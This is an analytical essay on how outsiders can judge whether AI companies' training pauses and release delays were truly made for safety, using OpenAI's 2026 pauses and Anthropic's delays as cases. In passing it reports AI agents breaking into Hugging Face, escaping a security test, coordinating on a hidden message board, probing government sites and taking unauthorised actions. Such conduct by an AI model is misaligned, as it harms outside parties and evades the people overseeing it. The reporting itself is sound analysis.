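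In April 2025 OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the company planned to release an open language model "in the coming months" (Willison, 2025). A promise like this can show a delay of a year but not one of a few weeks, because it doesn't include a date.

**Leaked roadmaps** can reveal a plan that the company never announced, and sometimes why it changed. In December 2025 the Financial Times obtained an internal memo in which Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Delays Products Amid Competitive Pressure* reported that OpenAI was delaying other products as Google and Anthropic caught up. Without the leak, outsiders might not have known that those products were planned. But a leaked roadmap may be out of date, and the leaker chooses which parts to share.

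A company can't start a large training run until the chips for it have power. If the data centre opens in March, a run that starts in March may be on schedule, even if the company announced in January that it was holding the run for safety. The opening date gives the earliest possible start, but it doesn't show whether the company planned to use the chips immediately.

Companies like to have something to launch at their own conferences, so the date of a conference hints at a model's target release date. This is weak evidence, because the company could present something else there.

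It's best to use two or three of these and state the baseline as a range. The company's own target date can mislead, even if it was leaked, because software projects often miss their targets for ordinary reasons. Suppose a company aims for 1 June, usually finishes a month after its target, and this time pauses for two weeks and finishes on 15 July. The model is six weeks behind the target but only two weeks behind the expected date, so blaming the pause for all six weeks would overstate its effect threefold.

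### Why a two-week stop may not be a two-week delay

Even with a perfect baseline, a stop can be longer or shorter than the delay it causes. Staff might use the break to fix bugs that would have held up the run later, which would shorten the delay. Restarting a big training run can take time, and the company may resume under stricter rules that slow later work, both of which would lengthen it.

OpenAI's new monitoring is an example of the last effect. The company estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run a model. With a fixed number of chips, a ten-week job that consisted entirely of running monitored models would take about twelve weeks. The extra two weeks would equal the length of the pause itself and would recur with every such job. The true slowdown could be much smaller, because OpenAI could add chips or cut other work, and it said that the overhead varied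 a lot between jobs. The monitoring continued after the pause ended, so a record that stops on the day training resumes will omit any later slowdown it causes.

### What a dated trigger can prove

Firm dates can rule out suspected causes that came too late to trigger a delay. OpenAI attributed its summer slowdown to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that Astra might reach "critical", the top cyber-risk level in its safety rules. A model could reach that level by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended real-world systems without human help. Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test* noted that OpenAI said Astra played no part in the breach, so the two problems were separate.

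OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on 7 August. If the two-week pause began in late July, that conclusion can't have caused it, though earlier signs in Astra's tests might have contributed. The conclusion better explains the later stops. It led OpenAI to demand its strictest security for Astra jobs, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it couldn't rule out the critical level.

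Altman gave Heath a somewhat different explanation, attributing the decision to a collection of research observations showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to the news aggregator Techmeme. This may be a broader account of the same events, because OpenAI's investigation of the breach found other misbehaviour in training. But observations spread over several months have no single date, so an outsider can't check them against the start of the pause. The breach is the easiest of the three explanations to test.

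Whether a stop was fast depends on when the company learned of the problem. The models began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July, but OpenAI didn't know until 19 or 20 July, so a stop on 20 July was a fast response. It was about eight weeks late if measured from the first signs in late May. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI detected its models' shared message board only after the hack. OpenAI's later account is worse for the company in one respect, because somebody had seen activity on the board but the warning didn't reach the people who needed it.

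A trigger that comes before a pause might not have caused it. A company might have already planned a break in training for the last week of July, perhaps to install new chips, and then cited the breach because it was a better explanation. The dates would be the same in either case. The named trigger may also be only part of what the company knew. Kahn reported that the research firm Transluce had found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered questions about it. If the agent was OpenAI's, the company had a second reason to stop that weekend.

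### Precaution or repair

OpenAI's two pauses could have been precautions or repairs. If they were precautions, OpenAI stopped because it feared what its models might do next. If they were repairs, it stopped to fix the security holes its own models had used to break into its network, as any company would after a break-in. Both are safety reasons, but only the first suggests that OpenAI would stop before an incident.

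The first stop looks mostly like a security fix. It covered jobs that could run code or reach the internet, where the security holes were, and OpenAI restarted each job once it met the new requirements. A company with no interest in AI risk would probably have done much the same for a few days.

The events of early July support this reading too. OpenAI found a security problem in the same system, patched it, and restarted its tests within days. It ordered a long pause only after it learned that its models had attacked another company. OpenAI's account of the missed warnings makes it plausible that the people in charge in early July didn't know what the models had been doing. If they didn't, we can't tell whether the company would have paused over the models' behaviour alone.

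The hold on the largest run is better evidence of precaution. OpenAI said it first wanted more evidence of alignment, which it wouldn't need just to fix a network. The hold also outlasted the emergency, since it was still in place 37 days after OpenAI connected its models to the attack. But this stop is the least well documented. We don't know whether the run was otherwise ready to begin, so we can't be sure the hold changed anything.

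The two readings of the September stop imply different times for resuming work. OpenAI had already blocked the gap at two separate layers by the time it published its report on 25 September, CCTV reported. If it only wanted to repair that gap, it could have resumed soon afterwards. Instead it said it would wait until it had confirmed the fix and done more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). The stop was also broader than the one in July, although OpenAI described the incident as less severe. This suggests that OpenAI was looking for other gaps as well as repairing the known one. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that the company's testing agents found new routes to the internet.

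The September stop still began with an incident, and Kahn concluded that OpenAI's August improvements were insufficient. A strong precautionary policy would specify in advance what evidence a company needs before training can go ahead. OpenAI moved in this direction on 28 September, during the pause, with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Such documents would help outsiders if companies published them with dates. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its main safety rules at the time, which makes it hard to check the pauses against a fixed standard.

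### Legal exposure and reputation

A company whose models have just broken into someone else's systems has a legal reason to stop as well as a safety reason. If it continued the same tests and the models broke in again, it would struggle to claim that the second break-in was an accident. Both reasons arise on the day of the breach, so you can't tell them apart by its date.

Dates are more useful for checking claims about particular political events. On 10 August Senator Bernie Sanders published a letter threatening action against OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta if they didn't respond to the incidents, and TechSpot wondered how much the letter influenced OpenAI. It came too late to have caused a pause that began in late July, but it could have affected the announcement eight days later, or how long the largest run stayed on hold.

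The September sequence is less clear. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, noted that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. That timing might suggest that trouble with the government caused the pause. However, Carroll wrote that inference "remains stopped", which implies that the stop was already under way and favours the incident of 20 September as the trigger. OpenAI would have known about its agents' behaviour on the government websites before it told the public, though, so both may have mattered.

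The argument that OpenAI slowed down to protect its reputation starts with the publicity around the August announcement. Altman discussed the slowdown in an interview with TIME and admitted company "missteps". ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) described the interview as covering a run of troubles before OpenAI's planned share sale. The timing also made OpenAI look more careful than its main rival, Anthropic, which had said a few days earlier that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a new report. Weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training that summer.

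But OpenAI didn't disclose its two-week pause until it was over. A company that stopped training mainly to improve its reputation would have had little reason to wait, unless it wanted time to prepare a better story. Reputation therefore explains the interview better than it explains the pause. It is also a weak explanation for the September pause, because OpenAI had to admit that its new security had failed to explain why it was pausing.

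OpenAI later used the September pause to argue for rules that would bind its competitors. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported their argument that without shared rules, cautious companies fall behind. OpenAI gave the pause as an example and said it had come "at a real competitive cost". That may well be true, but the example supports OpenAI's argument better if the pause set the company back further. Work stopped for 11 days, but we can't tell how much later any model was ready without knowing what OpenAI had planned to do with those days.

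## Work out what the delay cost the company

It costs a company nothing to say that it delayed a model for safety. The explanation is easier to believe if the delay lost the company a lot of money, since a company that didn't care about the danger would probably not have accepted the loss. So an outsider should estimate what the delay cost, and what the company expected it to cost when it made the decision.

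### Why cost is evidence of motive

The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as his example. Employers can see which applicants have studied but not which are able. Suppose an able worker produces 2 units and an ordinary worker produces 1, and employers pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce. A course of length *y* costs an ordinary worker *y* and an able worker *y*/2, because able workers find studying easier.

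Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone who has taken a course of length 1.5, and 1 to everyone else. An able worker who takes the course ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. An ordinary worker who takes it ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so ordinary workers don't take it. Employers can then identify the able workers even if the course teaches nothing. If the course had length 0.5, ordinary workers would take it too, and employers couldn't use it to tell the two groups apart.

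The same reasoning applies to delays. A sincere company loses as much revenue as an insincere one, but it also gets something it values, which is less danger. Call the commercial cost of the delay C, the benefit to the company's reputation R, and the value the company itself puts on the added safety S. Then:

an insincere company delays if R > C

a sincere company delays if R + S > C

Here are three delays of different cost, with invented numbers. Reputation is worth $1 billion to both companies, and only the sincere one values the added safety, at $2 billion:

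| Cost of the delay | Insincere company's net gain | Sincere company's net gain | Who delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion | Both |
| $2 billion | −$1 billion | $1 billion | Only the sincere company |
| $4 billion | −$3 billion | −$1 billion | Neither |

A delay is a costly signal of concern for safety only if it is too expensive for an insincere company to copy, but not too expensive for a sincere one. We can't infer a motive from a cheap delay, because either kind of company might accept it. A company that refuses a very expensive delay may still be sincere, because even people who care about a danger have a limit to what they will pay to avoid it.

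Only the cost the company expected is relevant to its motive. If a rival unexpectedly launches a hit the following month, the delay may turn out to be ruinous, but the company did not choose to accept that loss.

If a company tells nobody about a delay, R is close to zero, and a wish to look good can hardly explain even a modest cost. The company may still plan to reveal the delay later, so an outsider should check how long it kept quiet and how widely it eventually publicized the delay.

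Finally, S can include commercial benefits. A company that delays training to stop thieves from copying its model protects its own investment as well as the public, who might be harmed if someone misused the copy. A purely commercial company might pay a good deal to protect that investment. In this case a high cost shows that the company took theft seriously, but doesn't show whether it was thinking of the public or its shareholders.

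### Four kinds of costly signal

Political scientists took up the idea because governments face a similar problem when they try to convince each other that a threat or promise is real. James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in 1997, and Kai Quek added two more in 2021. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They differ in when the company pays and whether it can get anything back:

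- A company ties its hands when it makes a public promise that would be embarrassing or expensive to break. It pays only if it breaks the promise. An example is a pledge not to release a model until an outside auditor has approved it.
- Sunk costs are paid up front and are gone whatever happens next, like money spent on guarding a data centre.
- Instalment costs fall due over time. A company that commits itself to independent tests of every future model has to pay for each round.
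- Reducible costs also come up front, but the company can earn some of them back. Making a model easier to inspect takes work now, and may later attract customers who need to know how it reaches its answers.

A sceptic should check how the company could escape each kind of cost. If the company has tied its hands with a promise, the sceptic should look for vague wording that would let it break the promise without anyone noticing. If it is paying in instalments, it may quietly stop after the first. If the cost is reducible, the sceptic should ask how much the company expects to recover.

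### The first Claude, held back in 2022

One of the CSET report's examples is Anthropic's decision not to release the first version of Claude. In March 2023, Anthropic disclosed in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it had trained the model in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. It generally didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and it began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. According to later accounts, training ended in the summer, and Anthropic also wanted more internal safety testing and hoped to avoid setting off a race.

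Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treated the lost revenue as an instalment cost and thought it made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. They added that hardly anyone had noticed, because Anthropic had explained the delay in the middle of a long document. At the time, Toner sat on the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, so she had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic.

For most of the delay, the public didn't know that Claude existed, so Anthropic gained little reputation from holding it back. This supports the company's claim that it delayed the model for safety. But Anthropic disclosed the delay on 8 March 2023, six days before it launched Claude, when a reputation for restraint could help to sell the product.

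The cost is much harder to establish. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it quickly became a household name. In hindsight, Anthropic may have given up the chance to be first, which could have been worth billions. But hardly anyone expected this in the summer of 2022. Even OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a "research preview", a label companies don't usually give a product they expect to be very profitable. Anthropic probably thought it was giving up some early revenue from a chatbot of uncertain appeal.

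There are also ordinary explanations for at least part of the delay. Anthropic was about a year old and had started as a research company. It had raised $580 million in April 2022, so it didn't urgently need customers. It may have had too few chips and engineers to serve the public, and the first version of Claude may not have been good enough.

The dates give these explanations some support. Once ChatGPT was out, holding Claude back could no longer prevent a chatbot race, yet Anthropic took another 104 days to launch. It spent some of that time testing Claude with a few business partners. If it needed those 104 days to turn the model into a product and could have started on 1 July 2022, it would have launched in mid-October instead of mid-March. On those assumptions, the decision to hold Claude back delayed the launch by about five months, although more than eight passed between July and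 the launch.

The 2022 delay is therefore reasonable evidence that Anthropic's leaders meant what they said about races, but weak evidence that they would accept a large, known loss. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the company had "at many points" given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. To test that claim, we need a case where the company knew it had more to lose.

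### What Anthropic gave up in 2026

By November 2026, Anthropic had a lot to lose. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. The company listed its shares on 19 November in a sale that raised $81 billion, the largest on record according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

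Eleven days later, Amodei announced the pretraining delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. According to Nolan, Anthropic had also tightened its internal security to make its models harder to steal.

The months alone don't establish the exact length of the delay. If pretraining starts on 1 January, a delay of exactly six weeks means that Anthropic had planned to start on 20 November. If it had planned to start on 1 November, the delay is almost nine weeks. Outsiders don't know the planned day, so they lack a baseline here too.

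Several news reports called this a delayed release, confusing it with two other decisions in the same essay. In passages that Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests). He wrote that it had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its controls. Those decisions must concern other models, because nobody can release or use a model whose pretraining hasn't begun. They may also have cost more in the short run, since a finished model could have been earning money. But an outsider can't estimate that cost without the models' names or the dates.

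Rojas noted that during the pretraining delay Anthropic kept selling all its existing models, including two it had released on 9 November. Any loss of revenue will therefore come later, when the next generation arrives behind schedule. Anthropic also kept doing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

We can put very rough bounds on that loss. Anthropic was earning about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. Suppose the new model would have raised revenue by 5%, and Anthropic loses only the six weeks of extra sales. The cost is then about $400 million. At the other extreme, suppose all of Anthropic's growth comes from new models and every future model also slips by six weeks. If revenue would otherwise keep growing by 45% a quarter, it would be about 16% lower at any given time:

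1 − 1.45^(−6/13) ≈ 0.16

Based on third-quarter revenue, that is more than $2.5 billion per quarter. The true figure could be below even the lower estimate if the smaller experiments make up most of the lost time, or if Anthropic used the spare chips to serve paying customers.

Anthropic could afford any of these amounts. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand before the share sale. The delay still cost money, but losing a billion dollars matters less to a company with that much cash than to one that needs the money to pay its staff.

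It also matters who bears the cost. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had to file before selling shares, describes a special class of stock that gives its seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust that is meant to have no financial interest in the company can generally elect a majority of the board. Ordinary investors therefore can't easily remove the people who ordered the delay. If the founders hold a lot of ordinary stock, they still lose money with the other shareholders, but their jobs are safer than those of most chief executives who slow down their main product.

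### Staff, the 14-day wait and the promise to extend

Amodei presented the delay together with other measures. In the preceding months, Anthropic had indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

Their salaries are a small part of the loss. If each of 100 people cost $2 million a year (an invented figure), the total would be $200 million, about 0.3% of annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. The greater loss is the work these people would have done on the next model, because few engineers know how to train one. But pretraining specialists have less to do while a pretraining run is on hold, so lending them to the security team in December takes little work away from the next model. The loss becomes large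 if they are still there in February, when they are needed for the run.

Anthropic had done something similar before. After its models took unauthorised actions in tests, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, gave pretraining researchers safeguards and security tasks, and stopped developing new product features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that each team had to meet security criteria before going back, which gave outsiders something specific to ask about. The November moves sound more lasting, but Amodei attached no similar criteria to them.

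The 14-day wait concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and proposed that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Because the wait applies to each such model, the company gives up research time repeatedly rather than all at once.

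Amodei's promise to extend the pretraining delay if necessary constrains the company a little, because people will remember it. But he didn't publish a standard that others could use to judge whether an extension is needed.

| Measure | Kind of signal | What would make it cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Sunk cost, partly reducible | The run wasn't ready in November, or smaller experiments recover the time |
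| More than 100 staff moved | Instalment cost | They return as soon as pretraining starts |
| 14-day wait for each frontier model | Instalment cost | Anthropic ends the experiment, or older models do the research almost as well |
| Promise to extend the delay | Tied hands | Anthropic alone decides whether it is satisfied |

Amodei had already partly committed himself in September, when he wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". If Anthropic had then carried on as before, critics would have quoted the line back at him. This makes the November delay look less spontaneous, though it also shows that the essay had some effect.

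What Anthropic told investors makes the delay more surprising. Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the share-sale filing that Anthropic did not intend to slow down alone and was playing down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. A month later, Anthropic announced a delay that no rival had promised to match. Either its plans changed or it had presented itself as more commercial to investors than to readers of Amodei's essays.

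### Was the delay in the prospectus the same one?

Anthropic had told investors about a pretraining delay before Amodei's essay, in the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a frontier model by more than a month to make the weights harder to steal and to protect its intellectual property. Anthropic didn't tell investors which model it had delayed, when the delay happened or whether the launch schedule had changed.

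The two accounts have a lot in common. Both concern the pretraining of a frontier model and the security of its weights, and "at least six weeks" is more than a month. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard, which would fit a decision made in October about a run planned for November. He also mentioned only one pretraining delay, although he was listing costly things Anthropic had done and would have had good reason to include a second.

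However, the prospectus came out before November, and in it Anthropic described the delay as already done. That would be an odd way to describe a postponement that hadn't started, unless Anthropic meant that it had already changed the schedule. The reasons also differ, because the reports of the prospectus mention theft and intellectual property but not alignment. An earlier delay is quite possible, since Anthropic had pretraining researchers working on security in the summer.

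The public record doesn't settle the matter. One delay seems somewhat more likely than two, mainly because Amodei would probably have mentioned the other.

If there was only one delay, Anthropic disclosed it five weeks before the essay, in a document where a false statement could lead investors to sue. Amodei is then less likely to have invented it afterwards to accompany his proposals. But Anthropic would also have first justified the delay partly as a way to protect its own property, and added alignment to its public explanation later. If there were two delays, Anthropic bore this kind of cost twice, and outsiders know almost nothing about the first.

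Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, so the warning shows that Anthropic thought the risk worth mentioning but is weak evidence that it expected a large loss.

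### Six weeks for the company, two or three days for the world

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over its nearest American rival, a six-week delay would use up about half of it. The same delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese competitor.

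Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated a delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of six weeks. The delay is so short because Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better training methods in December and use them in the run that starts in January, so the resulting model may be almost as good as it would have been without a pause.

Both claims can be right. Amodei compared the delay with the gaps between competitors, while Lifland estimated when dangerous AI would arrive. A company can fall behind its rivals without changing that date much, especially if the rivals keep developing their models.

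The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the forecasters' model, though it sounds smaller, because it recurs with every new AI model and slows the process that they expect to drive most of the progress. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

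*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The mathematician Häggström had earlier made a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumed six more generations of Claude before Anthropic loses control and no progress during each wait, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure is lower because in their model researchers keep working during each wait with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

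All these figures fall far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped in September to gain from an industry-wide slowdown. They also depend on one group's assumptions about how fast AI will improve itself, and nobody has yet seen AI do this from start to finish. I trust the ranking of the two measures more than the number of days.

How much a measure costs the company doesn't show how much it improves safety. Leaving a data centre idle for a month would be very expensive and might protect nobody. A company might also prevent a disaster at very little cost by filtering instructions for making a pathogen out of its training data.

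The two-to-three-day estimate leaves out some of the delay's safety benefits. If Anthropic uses the time to stop a criminal group or a foreign government from stealing the weights, the delay could be well worth it even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later. The same goes for six weeks of extra alignment work by more than 100 skilled people. But if a less careful rival takes the lead in the meantime, Anthropic will have borne the full commercial cost and the world may be no safer.

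### What the share price can tell us

If investors thought the delay would be expensive, we would expect Anthropic's shares to fall. Nolan reported that they rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited a Reuters report of a rise of about 8% in early trading, to $98.85.

The 8% rise to $98.85 doesn't prove that the delay cost the company nothing, or even made it money, because the shares had already been moving a lot. Anthropic sold them at $83, they opened 34% higher on 19 November, and they fell below $83 the following week. The rise implies a previous close of about $91.50, so the shares had recovered by at least 10% from their low before Amodei published anything.

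Financial economists usually compare a share's move with the move they would have expected that day, given what the rest of the market did. They need months of past prices to estimate the expected move, and Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days. If the standard deviation of the daily change were 5%, the shares would move up or down by 7% or more on about one day in six with no special news.

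Investors also had other news to react to. Over the weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Some experts dismissed the rumours, but they might have excited investors. Amodei's essay also proposed regulation that would bind his competitors. If the delay was the one in the prospectus, investors had known about it for five weeks and had little reason to react to it again.

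Even if the delay did cause the rise, investors may have thought that six weeks hardly mattered, that better security made Anthropic's main asset safer, or that a model worth delaying must be very powerful. These explanations have different implications for what the delay cost, and we can't tell from the price which one investors had in mind. The rise also doesn't show that Anthropic expected it. An internal forecast from October would be better evidence of the company's motive than the market's reaction in November.

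### Was it just a gap between training runs?

A reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had simply reached a gap between pretraining runs. This is the most damaging objection, because the delay would then have cost the company nothing (C = 0), and an insincere company could have made the same announcement.

Anthropic released new models in September, October and November, but those dates don't show whether its pretraining chips were free. A model's pretraining ends well before its release, and a company can pretrain one model while it finishes another.

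Amodei's wording counts against the objection. He wrote that Anthropic had moved the run from November, not just that no run would start before January, so his statement was false if Anthropic had never planned to start in November. It could still be true but misleading, for example if November was an optimistic target that the team was going to miss.

Other readers of the post defended Anthropic. One said that the company was also moving staff, which was a sacrifice beyond the delay. This is a fair point about the company's overall sincerity, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company can most easily spare its pretraining staff between runs. Another argued that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, somebody inside would blow the whistle. A whistleblower would probably expose an outright lie, but would be less likely to expose a flattering description of an ordinary schedule,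 because most employees might not know the schedule in detail or might honestly believe the description.

On the present evidence, the delay probably cost Anthropic something, because Amodei made a specific claim that many colleagues could contradict. How much it cost is still unclear. From January 2027, outsiders can start to check:

- Whether Anthropic explains what changed before it starts the run. If it publishes the standard it set, with the security improvements and alignment results that met it, the safety explanation becomes more plausible. A start without any explanation would fit a planned gap equally well.
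- Whether outside evaluators confirm the November date. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture have staff inside Anthropic with "employee-like access". If they saw that the chips, data and code were ready in November, that would largely answer the objection.
- What the chips reserved for the run did in November and December. Heavy use for the later training of other models would suggest a natural gap, unless Anthropic had planned to do both at once.
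- Whether the reassigned staff stay where they are once pretraining begins and their old teams want them back.
- Whether Anthropic extends the delay. An extension would be costly and hard to explain as a gap in the schedule. If there is no extension, we learn little, because Anthropic may have met its standard or may have set a low one.
- Whether its first annual report as a listed company dates the delay in the prospectus and mentions any effect on launches or revenue.
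- Whether it publishes the date on which it finishes training its next frontier model and the date on which it first uses that model for capabilities research. Without both dates, nobody outside can tell whether it waited 14 days.

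## Check whether the company had the computing capacity to release

A company can finish a model but lack the chips to release it, because customers of its older models are using most of them. To outsiders, a delay caused by a chip shortage looks much like one caused by unfinished safeguards.

Claude Mythos Preview is a good practice case. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, saying it was too good at hacking for public release. Nine weeks later it released a public version. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) described sceptics who wondered whether Anthropic simply couldn't handle the extra demand.

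### How a shortage of chips delays a release

A company serves a model by loading the model's weights into the memory of a group of chips and reserving more memory for each conversation in progress. The chips produce the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A larger model needs more memory and more calculation for each token, so the same chips can serve fewer people. If the company has no spare chips, it can launch the new model only by taking chips from existing customers or its own researchers.

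A company short of chips could still release a model on time by charging a high price, capping how much each customer uses, selling only to businesses or renting more chips. It could also free up chips by using fewer itself. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has said that internal use takes up compute that could bring in billions more in revenue, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. A company that says it lacks chips for a release may therefore mean it prefers to use them for something else.

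### A worked example

Suppose a company can serve 100 units of work at once. Existing customers use 85 units, 50 of them on its best model. When a better model comes out, some of the work on the old one moves across:

total load = current load + work that moves × (relative cost − 1)

The relative cost is the compute the new model needs for a task, divided by what the old model needed. It depends on the compute per token and on how many tokens the model uses. These are invented cases, and they assume that the launch attracts no new customers:

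| Share of the 50 units that moves | Compute per token | Tokens per task | Total load | Fits in 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times the old model's | Same | 125 | No |
| 20% | 5 times | Half as many | 100 | Just |
| 20% | 2 times | Same | 95 | Yes |
| 50% | 2 times | Same | 110 | No |

In the top row, the work that moved had used only a tenth of the company's capacity, but moving it overloads the whole system. Reducing the computing capacity needed to run the model solves the problem in the third row. If the model is more popular than expected, as in the last row, the company is short of capacity again.

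Outsiders rarely know how much computing one model needs compared with another, but prices are a rough guide. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview's tokens cost five times as much as those of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model when the Preview was announced. But on one test of web research, Mythos used 4.9 times fewer tokens, so the cost per task was almost the same. If every task were like that, the total load in the example would be about 85 and there would be no shortage.

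But the test used a fixed set of questions, and customers tend to give a better model bigger jobs. When the public version came out, Dianne Penn of Anthropic told Fortune that people could use it for very long projects, "potentially overnight". A model that runs all night uses a lot of compute even if each step uses little.

### Signs of a shortage

An outsider can look for several signs that a company is short of chips, though each has other possible explanations:

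- The company caps how much customers can use. It may do this to ration chips, or to stop people from reselling access.
- Its services go down when demand rises. Faulty software can also cause outages, so it helps to check whether they cluster at busy hours.
- It charges a high price for the new model. This discourages use, but the company may just think customers will pay.
- It signs new chip deals. The date to note is when the chips start working, which can be a year or more after the announcement.
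- It cuts the price later. It may have made the model cheaper to run or found more chips, but it may also be responding to a competitor.

Anthropic showed all of these signs in 2026. *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that by April the company had struggled on and off for months to keep its services online as demand surged. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, Kim (2026) wrote that, in his own experience, Claude often became unusable.

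Anthropic was also buying computing power quickly. It expanded a deal with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts (AI companies measure computing capacity by the electricity it uses). That capacity only begins to arrive in 2027, so it can't explain a release in June 2026. A deal with Elon Musk's xAI is more relevant, because Anthropic was renting chips that already existed. According to a summary by mitchens84 (2026) of a Bloomberg interview with Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, the deal costs $1.25 billion a month and Anthropic's revenue is $47 billion a year. Anthropic probably wouldn't spend almost a third of its revenue on the deal if it had chips to spare.

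Dario Amodei provided perhaps the best evidence himself. In Emily Chang's interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said Anthropic had planned for compute to grow tenfold in a year, which is about 1.8-fold in a quarter:

10^(1/4) ≈ 1.8

Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. If usage grew as fast as revenue, and the company had planned for steady growth, demand at the end of March was almost 70% higher than planned. Amodei denied that Anthropic had bought too little compute "by any reasonable standard", arguing that nobody could sensibly have planned for such growth. That is a fair defence of the plan, but the company would still have been short of chips.

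These signs show that Anthropic was almost certainly short of chips when it announced Mythos. It is harder to tell whether the shortage delayed the public release, because the company kept selling its other models throughout.

### From the leaked draft to Fable 5

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 March | Fortune reveals a leaked draft announcement of Mythos, which Anthropic has finished training |
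| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts it to selected organisations |
| 8 April | OpenAI tells its investors that it has far more compute than Anthropic |
| 29 April | A US official says the White House opposes giving Mythos to about 70 more organisations |
| 1 May | Axios publishes Anthropic's statement that compute is not a constraint |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected users |
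| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and cuts costs for some users |

The leaked draft is valuable because Anthropic wrote it before anyone had accused it of hiding a chip shortage. Nolan (2026) reviewed the draft after Anthropic left it in a publicly searchable store, and reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* that it described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. In the same draft, Anthropic warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks and planned to give defenders a head start.

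Sceptics rely on wording from copies that later appeared online. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes them as calling the model "very expensive for us to serve" and saying that Anthropic was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release". The Decoder says only that these copies are allegedly the leaked posts, but found that they matched Fortune's reporting. Anthropic described the leaked material as early drafts.

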